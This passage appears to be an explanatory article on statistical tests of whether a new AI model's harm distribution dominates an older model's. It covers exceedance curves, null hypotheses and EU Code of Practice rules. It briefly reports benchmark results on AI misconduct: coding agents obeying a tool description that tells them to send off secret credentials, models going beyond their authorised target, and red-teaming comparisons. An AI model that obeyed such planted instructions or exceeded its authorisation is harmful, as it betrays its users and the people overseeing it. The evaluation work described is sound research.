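# Testing whether a new AI model's harm distribution dominates the old one's

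## What it means for one model's harms to dominate another's

Stochastic dominance ranks two uncertain outcomes by their whole probability distributions. One distribution dominates another when it is at least as good at every level of outcome, so people who disagree about how much each level matters can still agree on the ranking. Economists developed the idea to compare investments and income distributions. In *PySDTest*, a guide to a software package for such comparisons, Lee and Whang (2024) trace the idea to two 1969 papers, one by Hadar and Russell and one by Hanoch and Levy, and credit McFadden with the first statistical tests, in 1989.

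The same question comes up when a developer wants to replace an AI model already in use (the old model) with a candidate (the new model) and claim that the candidate is safer. The evidence is usually an average, which can improve even as the worst outcomes become more common. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), addressed to the US standards agency, warns that averages can mask how severe a system's failures are, and that rare catastrophic failures may be less acceptable than frequent benign ones. A dominance claim rules out an increase in the worst outcomes, because it means that at every level of severity, harm at least that bad is no more likely with the new model than with the old.

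### Harm scores and exceedance curves

A harm score is a number that rates how harmful a single model output or a whole task is, with higher scores meaning more harm. A person or another model acting as judge may assign the score. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) used a judge model to score answers to dangerous requests as 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 or 1, and counted answers scoring 0.75 or higher as harmful. In *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations*, Lopez, Everett and colleagues (2026) had clinicians sort bad treatment suggestions into the World Health Organization's tiers of potential harm: mild, moderate, severe and death.

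The harm score of a language model's next output is a random variable, H, because prompts differ and the model can answer the same prompt differently each time. The exceedance curve of H gives the probability P(H ≥ h) that the score is at least h, for each severity level h. The curve never rises as h increases. The rate of harmful answers that Angell and colleagues measured is the point on such a curve at h = 0.75.

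The invented example used throughout compares an old model with three possible new ones. Its harm scale is 0 (no harm), 1 (minor), 2 (moderate), 3 (serious) and 4 (critical).

| Model | P(H ≥ 1) | P(H ≥ 2) | P(H ≥ 3) | P(H ≥ 4) | Mean score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old | 0.100 | 0.040 | 0.010 | 0.0010 | 0.1510 |
| New A | 0.080 | 0.028 | 0.006 | 0.0005 | 0.1145 |
| New B | 0.060 | 0.020 | 0.006 | 0.0020 | 0.0880 |
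| New C | 0.110 | 0.030 | 0.006 | 0.0005 | 0.1465 |

Subtracting neighbouring columns gives the probability of an exact score. For example, the old model scores exactly 2 on 0.040 − 0.010 = 3% of outputs. The mean score is the sum of the four probabilities, because an output that scores 3 counts once in each of the first three columns.

New A causes less harm than the old model at every level. New B causes far fewer harms overall but twice as many critical ones. New C causes more minor harms and fewer grave ones. The probabilities in the last column are small, but they matter when the model is used heavily. Angell and colleagues point out that a million queries a day, each with a one-in-a-million chance of a harmful answer, produce on average one harmful answer a day. In the example, the old model produces 1,000 critical harms per million outputs, A produces 500 and B produces 2,000.

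The order of two real models can reverse as severity rises. Lopez and colleagues planted harmful suggestions in a simulated clinician's notes and counted how many each model repeated. LLaMA-3.3-70B repeated slightly more of the mild suggestions than GPT-4o did (91.5% against 89.8%) and slightly more of the moderate ones (90.9% against 87.9%), but GPT-4o repeated more of the severe ones (90.2% against 82.0%). These are rates within each tier, not exceedance probabilities, and some of the gaps are small. Still, the order of the two models depends on the tier, which no single number would show.

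### First-order dominance

The new model dominates the old one at first order if

P(H_new ≥ h) ≤ P(H_old ≥ h) for every severity level h.

The new model's exceedance curve is then nowhere above the old one's. *Nonparametric two-sample tests for increasing convex order* (Baringhaus and Grübel, 2009) gives the equivalent definition for insurance losses and calls the relation the stochastic order. The definition allows equality, so two models with identical harm distributions dominate each other. Some authors require a strict inequality instead. *Testing for Restricted Stochastic Dominance* (Davidson and Duclos, 2008), which is about income distributions, ignores the difference because its tests cannot detect it.

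In the example A passes at all four levels. B fails at level 4 and C fails at level 1.

What the relation guarantees is easiest to see through a damage function d, which states how much damage an output with score h does. Let s₁ be the extra damage in going from score 0 to score 1, s₂ the extra damage from 1 to 2, and so on. Expected damage is then

E[d(H)] = d(0) + s₁P(H ≥ 1) + s₂P(H ≥ 2) + s₃P(H ≥ 3) + s₄P(H ≥ 4).

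If damage never falls as the score rises, none of the steps is negative, so lowering any of the four probabilities cannot raise the total. If the new model dominates at first order, its expected damage is therefore no larger than the old model's under any such damage function, and nobody has to decide how many minor harms equal one critical harm.

Conversely, if the new model's curve is higher at some level k, the new model is worse under at least one damage function. One such function equals 0 below k and 1 from k upwards, which makes expected damage equal to P(H ≥ k). Lee and Whang state the corresponding fact for investors. When two distribution curves cross, two investors who both prefer more money to less can rank the investments in opposite ways.

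B's mean score is 42% below the old model's, but B can still do more expected damage. If each step up the scale multiplies damage by ten, so that scores of 1 to 4 correspond to damage of 1, 10, 100 and 1,000, expected damage per output is 2.26 for the old model, 1.32 for A and 2.58 for B. B is also worse than the old model if the first three steps each add one unit of damage and the step from serious to critical adds more than 64, which is a reasonable assumption about critical harm.

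Splitting the mean into frequency and severity still hides the doubling of critical harms. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) defines an AI agent's safety risk as the probability of a violation times the expected severity when one occurs. With the harm score as severity, that is 0.100 × 1.51 for the old model and 0.060 × 1.47 for B. Both factors are lower for B, and their product is the mean again.

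Dominance does imply that the new model's mean score is no higher than the old one's, because the mean is the expected damage under one of the increasing damage functions. A new model with a higher mean score therefore cannot dominate the old one. Baringhaus and Grübel add that two distributions with the same mean are comparable at first order only if they are identical, so any real first-order improvement must also lower the mean.

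Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026) applied this reasoning to training in *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation*. Reinforcement learning from human feedback adjusts a model towards answers people prefer, and the usual safe version caps the expected harm of the model's answers. Chittepu and colleagues object that this cap guarantees nothing about the tail of the harm distribution. They replaced it with a penalty that pushes the whole distribution below that of a reference model.

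Much of this literature states first-order dominance in terms of quantiles, which is equivalent to stating it in terms of probabilities. The q-quantile of the harm score is the lowest score for which at least a share q of outputs score at or below it. First-order dominance means that every quantile of the new model is no higher than the corresponding quantile of the old model.

### Second-order dominance

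First-order dominance fails if expected damage rises under any increasing damage function, even one that few people would defend. C fails under a function that counts a minor harm as exactly as bad as a critical one. Expected damage then depends only on P(H ≥ 1), which rises from 0.100 to 0.110.

The weaker relation leaves such evaluators out. It considers only damage functions that are increasing and convex, meaning that each further step up the scale adds at least as much damage as the step before. The new model dominates at second order if

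E[max(H_new − t, 0)] ≤ E[max(H_old − t, 0)] for every threshold t.

The quantity on each side is the expected excess over t. Outputs that score t or less contribute nothing, and each of the others contributes the amount by which its score exceeds t. The measure comes from insurance. If H is a loss and a reinsurer pays whatever part of it lies above t, the expected excess is the pure premium for that contract, as *Convex Order Beyond Dimension One* (2026) explains. Actuaries call such a contract stop-loss cover, so they call the relation the stop-loss order. Mathematicians call it the increasing convex order. *Ordering of insurance risk* (Rüschendorf, 2008) describes it as the case in which every risk-averse agent prefers the smaller risk.

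When harm is scored in whole numbers, the expected excess over a whole number t is the sum of the probabilities of reaching each score above t. Between whole numbers, the expected excess is linear in t, so checking four thresholds is enough.

| Model | Excess over 0 | Excess over 1 | Excess over 2 | Excess over 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old | 0.1510 | 0.0510 | 0.0110 | 0.0010 |
| New A | 0.1145 | 0.0345 | 0.0065 | 0.0005 |
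| New B | 0.0880 | 0.0280 | 0.0080 | 0.0020 |
| New C | 0.1465 | 0.0365 | 0.0065 | 0.0005 |

A passes because first-order dominance implies second-order dominance whenever the means are finite. C also passes, which shows why second-order dominance is useful when two curves cross. B fails at the top threshold.

The guarantee follows from regrouping the earlier sum. Write e₀, e₁, e₂ and e₃ for the four expected excesses. Then

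E[d(H)] = d(0) + s₁e₀ + (s₂ − s₁)e₁ + (s₃ − s₂)e₂ + (s₄ − s₃)e₃.

For an increasing convex function, none of the multipliers is negative, so a model with smaller excesses has smaller expected damage. On the tenfold scale, C's expected damage is 1.37, compared with 2.26 for the old model.

An equivalent condition uses the tail average, which is the mean score among a given worst share of outputs, called expected shortfall or CVaR in finance. *A new characterization of second-order stochastic dominance* (Guan, Huang and Wang, 2024) uses the fact that one loss is smaller than another in this order exactly when its tail average is no larger at every share. Checking one share is not enough. Among the worst 1% of outputs, B averages 2.8 and the old model 3.1, which favours B. Among the worst 0.2%, B averages 4.0 and the old model 3.5, so B does not dominate the old model.

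Changing the numbers assigned to the harm levels doesn't affect first-order dominance as long as the levels stay in the same order, but it can affect second-order dominance, which also depends on the distances between levels. If the step from no harm to minor harm were twice as large as each of the other steps, C would have a mean of 0.2565, compared with 0.2510 for the old model, and would no longer dominate it.

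### Reversed signs in the economics literature

Economics texts compare incomes and returns, where higher values are better. Lee and Whang define the dominant distribution as the one with more probability on high values, and Davidson and Duclos define it as the one with more social welfare and less poverty. Nitsure, Mroueh and colleagues (2024) follow this convention when they rank language models in *Risk Aware Benchmarking of Large Language Models*, and prepare their scores so that larger is better. When the convention is applied to raw harm scores, the more harmful model is the "dominant" one. Chittepu and colleagues state their training goal this way, with the more harmful reference model dominating the trained one.

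Swapping the two names is enough for first-order dominance. It fails for second-order dominance because the economists' condition accumulates probability from the bottom of the scale, where an investor's losses lie, while the worst harms lie at the top. Negating every harm score first fixes this. Guan and colleagues state that second-order dominance between payoffs becomes the increasing convex order between losses when the signs change.

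The mistake gives the wrong result for B. The economists' condition compares the area under each cumulative curve, P(H ≤ x), up to every point x. On the raw scores, the areas up to 1, 2, 3 and 4 are 0.900, 1.860, 2.850 and 3.849 for the old model, and 0.940, 1.920, 2.914 and 3.912 for B. The old model's area is smaller everywhere, so it dominates under this condition. An analyst who then only swapped the names would report B as the safer model at second order, although it produces twice as many critical harms. When the signs of the scores are changed before the areas are compared, B does not dominate the old model.

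### The vocabulary of testing

All the probabilities above are true values from an invented example. An evaluator of real models has only a sample of scored outputs from each, and the sample curves can cross when the true curves don't, or the reverse.

A statistical test starts from a null hypothesis, an assumption that the evaluator rejects only if the data are strong evidence against it. The evaluator computes a number from the sample, called the test statistic, and rejects the null if the statistic passes a critical value. Here the null can be either that the new model dominates or that it does not, and rejecting one is evidence for the other.

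The significance level, commonly 5%, is the evaluator's limit on the probability of rejecting a true null hypothesis. It does not limit the probability of failing to reject a false one.

Power is the probability that the test detects a real difference. It grows with the size of the difference and the number of outputs. When power is low, we learn little from a failure to reject, because the test would probably have failed to reject even if there were a difference.

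The standard error measures how far an estimate typically lies from the true value because of random sampling. For a proportion p estimated from n independent outputs, it is √(p(1 − p)/n). *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) gives the example of an accuracy of 0.5 on 164 questions, which has a standard error of about 4 percentage points. For two models tested on separate samples, *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) calculates the standard error of the difference as the square root of the sum of the two squared standard errors, then divides the observed difference by it to get a z-score.

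With 10,000 outputs from each model, the true gap between A and the old model at level 1 is 0.020, about five times its standard error of 0.004. At level 4 the gap is 0.0005 and the standard error is nearly 0.0004, a ratio of about 1.3. A one-sided test at the 5% level requires an observed gap of about 1.64 standard errors, so at level 4 it would detect A's real improvement only about one time in three.

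The bootstrap, which Efron introduced in *Bootstrap Methods* (1979), is a general way to estimate how a statistic varies from sample to sample by reusing the data. The evaluator draws a new sample of the same size from the observed scores, with replacement, so that some scores appear twice and others drop out. The evaluator then recomputes the statistic, repeats this many times, and uses the spread of the results to estimate the sampling error. Miller considers the method unnecessary for a simple mean, where the formula above is enough, and reserves it for complicated sampling schemes or estimators. Dominance tests are often complicated in this way. A typical statistic is the largest gap between two curves, and at second order its distribution depends on the unknown harm distributions, so critical values can't be tabulated in advance. To get a critical value, the evaluator must resample in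 a way that makes the null hypothesis true. One method that Lee and Whang describe pools the scores of both models and draws two new samples from the pool, as if the models were identical.

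## Choosing the claim and the null hypothesis

Developers compare new models with their predecessors at release, and in the European Union a favourable comparison can exempt them from some safety duties. The wording of the claim about how the two models compare determines what the data must show, and so which null hypothesis an evaluator should try to reject.

### The European rule for "similarly safe or safer" models

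The EU's AI Act places extra obligations on providers of the most advanced general-purpose models, which may pose "systemic risks". Providers can show compliance by following a voluntary Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the EU published on 10 July 2025. The European Commission's page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the signatories, while xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that the Commission's AI Office gained the power to enforce the obligations on 2 August 2026 and sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August.

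An appendix to the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Safety and Security Chapter* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues) allows a developer to treat a new model as "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. The status applies to one systemic risk at a time, so a model could qualify on cyberattack risk but not on biological weapons risk.

The reference model must meet three conditions:

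1. It was on the market before the chapter's publication, or it has been through the full risk assessment, with an acceptable result and a report to the AI Office.
2. The developer knows enough about its design, capabilities and safeguards. The chapter presumes this for a developer's own models.
3. There are no other reasonable grounds to think its risks unacceptable.

A model released before July 2025 can therefore serve as the reference without ever having gone through the full assessment.

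First, the developer must foresee no materially different way for the harm to come about with the new model. Second, the new model must score "lower than or equal to (within a negligible margin of error)" the reference model on every relevant "light-weight" benchmark. A higher score counts as more dangerous because these benchmarks typically measure what a model can do. The developer may disregard small gains in capability that do not materially raise the risk. Third, the developer must know of no difference between the models that suggests a material increase in risk, and have no other reasonable grounds to expect one.

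A developer whose model qualifies has fewer duties:

- It need not have independent external evaluators test the model for that risk before release.
- It need not give outside evaluators free access to the model for monitoring after release.
- It need not publish a summary of its report on the model.
- If the model qualifies for every systemic risk the developer has identified, the six-monthly update of that report falls away too.

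The developer must still justify the status in its report to the AI Office and explain why no external evaluator took part. If the reference model later stops qualifying, the developer has six months to find another one or fulfill all the duties it skipped.

Samwald and colleagues give no numerical threshold for "negligible". Suppose a reference model completes 40% of 200 dangerous tasks and the new model completes 44% of another 200. The difference of 4 percentage points has a standard error of 4.9 points, so it is not statistically significant, and a developer might conclude that the scores are equal within the margin of error. But the one-sided 95% confidence interval includes increases of up to 12 points, which few people would call negligible. If a nonsignificant difference is enough, a smaller benchmark makes the condition easier to meet, whereas requiring the whole interval to lie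 below a fixed margin makes it harder to meet with a smaller benchmark.

The second reading fits the chapter better, because the chapter also requires developers to allow for measurement error "by incorporating a sufficiently wide safety margin". A developer who counts a noisy result as a tie has included no margin. The chapter again doesn't specify how wide the margin should be.

The European Commission's page mentions no amendment to the Code, and more recent official work on the Code concerns other clauses. The Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) interprets the rules on who inside a company manages risk. According to CADE's *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and copyright obligations*, when signatories and the AI Office discussed safety in July 2026, they covered monitoring models in use and the clauses that let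 a developer respond to competitors' unsafe releases.

The benchmark condition resembles dominance in that a gain on one benchmark can't offset a loss on another. But within each benchmark, the developer compares a single score. If that score were the mean harm score, New B from the invented example would pass easily despite producing twice as many critical harms. It could then fail only under the condition about other reasonable grounds, and only if the developer had looked at the critical harms separately.

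### How developers describe a new model's safety

Developers usually compare their models by rates or overall impressions. In its September 2026 system card (a document on a model's capabilities and safety) for Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic described the results of its standard safety evaluations as "mixed compared with Claude Mythos 5". Those evaluations cover requests that touch on its usage policy, user wellbeing, and bias and integrity. "Mixed" is more informative than a favourable average would have been, because it shows that the new model is not better across the board. Anthropic also reported no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak (a way around the safeguards) for the related Claude Fable 5.1, though how reassuring that is depends on how hard the testers searched.

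OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, calls the model the company's most aligned. Part of the evidence is a test of whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task goes beyond what its instructions allow. The older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, went beyond the authorised target 48% of the time, and GPT-6 Astra did so 0% of the time. OpenAI gives no interval or number of trials with these percentages.

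A gap that wide would be convincing even in a small test. With 25 tasks per model, it would mean about 12 failures against none, which would hardly ever happen by chance if the models were equally prone to fail. The zero alone is weaker evidence, because a model with a true failure rate of 11% would still get through 25 tasks without a failure about one time in twenty. The test also measures only how often a model oversteps, not how much damage results, so it can't support a claim about every level of severity.

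A claim that one model is safer than another also needs to name the configuration in which each was tested. OpenAI labels only the older model's figure "without production safeguards", so it is unclear whether both models ran under the same conditions. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) shows how much this can change a comparison. SecureBio, an outside tester of biological risks, asked models for help in evading screening. With the external filters switched off, an early variant of GPT-6.2 Astra rarely refused, whereas the earlier GPT-6 Astra had refused in that configuration. OpenAI then supplied an updated variant that refused every request. With full production safeguards, every variant refused throughout, so the early variant did worse than its predecessor on this task only when the filters were off.

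### Four claims

The word "safer" can mean at least four different things. In the table, D(h) = P(H_old ≥ h) − P(H_new ≥ h) is the improvement at severity level h. It is positive when the new model is less likely to cause harm at least that severe.

| Claim | Condition | Null to reject | True of |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower average harm (superiority) | New mean < old mean | New mean ≥ old mean | A, B, C |
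| No worse by more than a margin δ (noninferiority) | New mean < old mean + δ | New mean ≥ old mean + δ | A, B, C |
| No worse at any severity (first-order dominance) | D(h) ≥ 0 at every level | D(h) < 0 at one level or more | A |
| Strictly better at every severity in a range | D(h) > 0 at every level in the range | D(h) ≤ 0 at one level or more in the range | A; B for levels 1–3; C for levels 2–4 |

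Most people who ask whether a difference is significant are asking about superiority. Superiority would be easy to establish for B. With 10,000 outputs from each model, B's mean harm score is about ten standard errors lower than the old model's, even though B produces more critical harms.

Noninferiority testing comes from drug trials. If a new drug is cheaper or easier to take than the standard one, its maker needs to show only that it isn't appreciably less effective. The evaluator fixes the margin in advance and declares noninferiority if the upper confidence limit for the increase in harm is below it. Suppose the margin for New C is 0.015, about a tenth of the old model's mean. If 10,000 outputs per model reproduced the true means, C's mean harm would be 0.0045 lower than the old model's, with a standard error of 0.0068. That difference is too small to establish superiority, but the upper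 limit is an increase of 0.0067, well below the margin, so C is noninferior on average.

The margin is a judgement about how much extra harm is tolerable, and the developer should have to defend it before seeing the results. Even a small margin can add up over successive releases. If each of five new models is 10% more harmful than its predecessor, the fifth is 61% more harmful than the original model, even though each was within a 10% margin. Comparing every candidate with the same fixed reference avoids this. The European Code also appears to limit the drift, because a reference model released after July 2025 must have completed the full assessment, which rules out models that were exempted from parts of it.

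An evaluator can also test noninferiority at each severity level, with a separate margin for each. A single margin would not suit every level, because half a percentage point is small next to the old model's 10% rate of any harm but would allow the rate of critical harm to rise from 0.1% to 0.6%. Making each margin proportional to the old model's rate at that level avoids this problem, but showing that a rate of 0.1% has risen by less than a tenth of its value takes a very large sample.

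The third claim is hard to establish because first-order dominance allows ties. If the two models are equally harmful at some level, the claim may well be true, but no finite sample can rule out that the new model is slightly worse there. A developer therefore has to prove either the stronger fourth claim, that the new model is strictly better throughout a range, or a weaker claim that allows the new model to be worse by up to a set margin at each level.

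The fourth claim specifies a range because there is too little evidence at the extremes to establish dominance there. Davidson and Duclos show that with continuous distributions it is impossible to establish dominance over the whole scale, since the two curves meet at both ends.

### The two null hypotheses

Davidson and Duclos explain why the choice of null matters using a case with only three possible values. For harm scores, these could be no harm, some harm and grave harm. Every output scores at least "no harm", so dominance depends on only two gaps. The first, d₁, is the old model's probability of any harm minus the new model's. The second, d₂, is the same difference for grave harm. The new model dominates if neither true gap is negative.

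We can plot the two estimated gaps as a point, with d₁ on the horizontal axis and d₂ on the vertical. If the point is in the upper right quarter, the new model does better on both counts in the sample. The evaluator can reject the null of dominance if the point is significantly outside that quarter, and one clearly negative gap is enough to put it there. To reject the null of nondominance, the evaluator needs a point well inside the quarter, so both gaps must be significantly positive. The evaluator can reject neither null if the point falls between these two regions, in an L-shaped band along the edges of the quarter. A typical point in the band has one positive gap and one close to zero.

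The invented example fits this case if scores of 1 and 2 count as some harm and scores of 3 and 4 as grave harm. Suppose again that the samples reproduce the true probabilities. With 10,000 outputs per model, New A's gaps are 0.020 and 0.004, or 4.9 and 3.2 standard errors. Both exceed the one-sided 5% threshold of 1.64, so the evaluator can reject nondominance. With 1,000 outputs per model, the same gaps are 1.56 and 1.0 standard errors. Both are below the threshold, and the point falls in the band.

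New B also passes on this scale with 10,000 outputs, because merging serious and critical harm hides the rise in critical harm. New B does dominate on the merged scale, so the conclusion is correct for that scale, but the developer can then make claims only about serious and critical harm combined.

The two tests also handle multiple levels differently. When evaluators look for a violation of dominance, each extra level makes it more likely that they find one by chance, so they need a stricter threshold at each level to keep false alarms at 5% overall. Establishing dominance needs no such correction. If the new model does not strictly improve at every level, the true gap is zero or negative for at least one level, and that level passes its own 5% test at most about 5% of the time. All the levels therefore pass together at most about 5% of the time. However, this test detects a real improvement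 only if it shows up clearly at every level.

Most economists before Davidson and Duclos took dominance as the null. Davidson and Duclos attribute this to the habit of making the theory of interest the null hypothesis, and to this null being easier to formulate. Under this null, dominance is "either contradicted or uncontradicted, but cannot be established". They add that rejecting dominance can be unhelpful too, since it doesn't rank the two distributions. A rejection is more useful in a release decision, because it shows that the new model is worse somewhere. That refutes a claim of safety at every level, and the data will usually indicate where the model is worse.

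Failing to reject dominance is much less informative, particularly in a small study. Suppose a developer tests New B with 500 outputs. B produces critical harm on 0.2% of outputs, so a sample of that size would contain one critical harm on average, and 37% of such samples would contain none. A test with dominance as its null hypothesis will almost never reject it on that evidence. The developer could then accurately report no significant violation at any severity.

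A developer who wants a favourable result has a reason to collect less data if the null hypothesis is dominance, but more if it is nondominance, because a small sample then makes it harder to establish dominance. For a regulator deciding who should bear the burden of proof, this is a strong argument for the null of nondominance.

Failing to reject the null can still be informative when the test's power is known. If a study had a 95% chance of detecting a doubling of critical harm and found no violation, a doubling is unlikely. The evaluator can do better by setting a margin for critical harm and testing noninferiority at that margin. This shows directly whether the data exclude an increase that large.

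### What a developer may say after running both tests

Since the two tests answer different questions, an evaluator can run both on the same data and over the same range of severities.

| Null of dominance | Null of nondominance | What the developer may say |
|---|---|---|
| Not rejected | Rejected | The new model is less likely to cause harm at every severity level in the tested range. |
| Rejected | Not rejected | The new model is more likely to cause harm at one or more levels. It may still be better at others or on average. |
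| Not rejected | Not rejected | The data do not settle whether the new model dominates. The developer may report the estimated gaps with their intervals, and any margin the data support. |
| Rejected | Rejected | Nothing until someone finds the error. One result needs a clearly negative gap and the other needs every gap to be positive. |

Each rejection still carries the usual risk of error.

When severe harm is rare, the tests will often reject neither null hypothesis. The next table applies both tests to the full five-point scale, again with samples that match the true probabilities. Dominance is established if the gap exceeds 1.64 standard errors at all four levels, and contradicted if it falls below −2.24 standard errors at any level. The second threshold splits the 5% risk of a false alarm equally among the four levels.

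| New model | Outputs per model | Least favourable gap, in standard errors | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10,000 | 1.3 (critical) | Neither rejected |
| B | 10,000 | −1.8 (critical) | Neither rejected |
| C | 10,000 | −2.3 (minor or worse) | Dominance rejected |
| A | 100,000 | 4.1 (critical) | Nondominance rejected |
| B | 100,000 | −5.8 (critical) | Dominance rejected |

With 10,000 outputs, A and B both get the result "neither rejected", although A halves the rate of critical harm and B doubles it. A developer who treated that result as a pass would release both. With 100,000 outputs, A and B get different results.

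A developer without that much data could restrict the claim to levels 1 to 3. With 10,000 outputs, the least favourable gap in that range is 3.2 standard errors for both A and B, which is enough to establish dominance there if the developer chose the range before looking at the results. Because the same claim could be made for both, readers need to know that it does not cover critical harm separately.

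## Collecting harm scores that can be compared

The calculations so far assumed that the 10,000 outputs from each model were independent and correctly scored. Evaluators often give a model the same prompt many times and have another model score the outputs, and both can distort a comparison. Evaluators also have to decide what to count, which prompts to use and what scale to score on, and a dominance claim holds only for those choices.

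### Outputs, prompts and tasks

A harm score can describe a single output, a prompt or a whole task. Suppose the old model always causes harm on 10% of prompts and never on the rest, while New A has an 8% chance of causing harm each time it answers any prompt. Counted by output, New A is safer, with a harm rate of 8% against 10%. But if a user tries each prompt 20 times, the old model causes harm at least once on 10% of prompts and New A does so on about 81%, because 1 − 0.92²⁰ ≈ 0.81.

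The evaluator could instead score each prompt by its probability of harm. The two curves then cross, because New A has more prompts with a risk of at least 5% (all of them, compared with a tenth for the old model) but fewer with a risk of 50% (none, compared with a tenth). Dominance is hardest to achieve with this score. The risk from a single output and the risk from the worst of several independent tries both rise with the prompt's probability of harm, so a new model whose prompt probabilities dominate at every severity level also dominates on those two measures. The example shows that the reverse is not true.

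*V3AST-Bench* (Feng, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) tested coding agents, which are models that edit files and run programs through software called a harness. Each of the 212 tasks contained a trap, such as a tool description containing an instruction to send off secret credentials. Every agent attempted every task four times, and programs checked afterwards whether the harm occurred. The table, calculated from the published counts, shows the share of task–harness combinations in which harm occurred at least a given number of times.

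| Model | At least 1 run of 4 | At least 2 | At least 3 | All 4 | Share of all runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 56.6% | 53.0% | 49.7% | 45.1% | 51.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 25.4% | 20.5% | 17.3% | 13.4% | 19.1% |
| GPT-5.5 | 67.4% | 62.4% | 57.7% | 52.1% | 59.9% |
| Qwen3.7-Max | 73.8% | 63.4% | 54.7% | 44.1% | 59.0% |

Qwen3.7-Max caused harm in slightly fewer runs than GPT-5.5 but on more tasks, so which model is safer depends on whether you count runs or tasks. Opus 4.8 did better than Opus 4.6 in every column. To avoid mistaking an incompetent agent for a safe one, Feng and colleagues left out any task whose harmless version the agent could not complete every time, so the rows cover somewhat different tasks.

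A single output provides little information about a prompt's probability of harm. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) sampled Llama 3.1 8B 20 times per prompt and found that, for about 7.5% of prompts, the verdict on one output differed from the majority verdict. Broadwater (2026) found in *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* that repeated sampling can also change how models compare.

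The evaluator must also define what counts as part of an output. Latif, Dailey and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs*, judged the final answer and the visible reasoning separately, because a model can include dangerous help in its reasoning and then refuse in its answer. They also reported how often the model gave an answer at all, so that readers would not mistake a missing answer for a refusal.

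The best unit to score depends on how the harm would happen. A single output is suitable for ordinary users who ask once. For attackers who can retry, the worst output from many tries is more relevant. For agents, it makes sense to score the whole task, since the damage may come from a series of steps that each look harmless.

### The choice of prompts

A test result applies only to the mix of prompts used in the test. Suppose that 10% of the test prompts are adversarial, meaning they were written to provoke harm. The old model causes harm on 5% of the ordinary prompts and 55% of the adversarial ones, while New A causes harm on 6% and 26%. These rates give the same totals as before, 10% for the old model and 8% for New A. But if only 1% of real prompts are adversarial, the totals become 5.5% and 6.2%, and the old model is safer. An evaluator can guard against this by testing each kind of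 prompt separately. If the new model dominates on both kinds, it dominates on any mixture of them.

The size of a real improvement can vary just as much. On the tasks that Feng and colleagues could compare, Opus 4.8's harm rate was 20.6 percentage points lower than Opus 4.6's when the user asked for something dangerous, and 40.4 points lower when the danger came from files or other material the agent met while working. The harness can even change which of two models causes harm more often. With a simple harness called Mini-SWE-agent, GLM-5.3 caused harm on 28.4% of tasks and GPT-5.6 Sol on 60.8%. With OpenAI's Codex harness, the figures were 77.0% and 63.6%.

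Fixed benchmarks are easy to repeat, but they often use prompts selected because they produce harmful output. *Scam2Prompt* (Chen, Saba and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models insert links to scam websites when a developer asks for ordinary code. Four models released in 2024 did so in about 4.2% of the programs they wrote. Chen and colleagues then built a benchmark from 1,377 prompts on which all four models had produced such links. On this benchmark, seven models released in 2025 had rates between 12.9% and 47.3%. Chen and colleagues warn that these stress-test rates do not estimate how often the problem occurs in normal use.

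Selecting prompts this way would be unfair if the old model were one of the four, because it would start with a failure rate of 100% and any new model would look like an improvement. Running the old model again removes only part of the bias. When Chen and colleagues tested GPT-4o, one of the original four, on the finished benchmark, it failed on 50% of the prompts. Some of its original failures were probably due to chance, though differences in the test setup may also have contributed. The selected prompts still target GPT-4o's weaknesses more closely than those of a model not used in the selection.

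Red-teaming, in which testers search for prompts that make a model produce harmful output, has a similar problem. Kaur (2026) argues in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* that a harm rate depends not only on the model but also on how testers try to elicit harm, the threat they have in mind, and the scoring and sampling rules. If testers reuse attacks that worked on the old model, and the developer has since trained the new model to resist them, the comparison will favour the new model. Testers should spend equal effort finding new attacks against each model.

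A random sample of real use is not selected for either model's failures, and it comes closest to measuring what most people mean by "safer". However, it contains few severe harms, and people may use the new model differently from the old one.

### The severity scale

First-order dominance requires people to agree on which harms are more severe. This can be hard when harms differ in kind. For example, people may disagree about whether a privacy breach is worse than bad medical advice. When they do, the evaluator can test each kind of harm separately.

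The labels must also describe harm. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), a study of model judges, used a five-point scale from explicit refusal to full compliance with a harmful request, and counted scores of 3 or more as harmful. It told labellers to ignore whether the instructions would work. On such a scale, a useless recipe for a weapon can score higher than a partial recipe that works. A new model that dominates on this scale complies less, but it doesn't necessarily cause less harm.

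Second-order dominance also depends on the distances between levels, as in the earlier New C example. Latif and colleagues trained a model with a reward that falls by the same amount for each step on a five-point harm scale. That may work well in training, but in a test of second-order dominance, equal steps would make going from a refusal to slight help as bad as going from nearly complete to complete help. Distances have a clear meaning when the score is money lost or the number of records leaked. Otherwise, the evaluator should state the assumed distances and check whether the result holds under other reasonable ones.

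### Paired designs and repeated outputs

In a paired design, both models answer the same prompts. Some prompts are more dangerous than others for any model, and comparing the models prompt by prompt removes much of that variation. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) gives the standard error of the average difference as √(Var(d)/n), where d is the difference between the models' scores on one prompt and n is the number of prompts. This standard error is smaller than the unpaired one when both models tend to fail on the same prompts.

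Asking each prompt several times gives better information about that prompt, but the outputs are not independent pieces of evidence. The intraclass correlation ρ measures how alike they are. It is the share of the total variance that comes from differences between prompts. At ρ = 0 the outputs behave as if each had its own prompt, and at ρ = 1 every output repeats what the first one showed. With m outputs per prompt, the variance of the estimated harm rate is larger than for independent outputs by a factor called the design effect:

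design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ.

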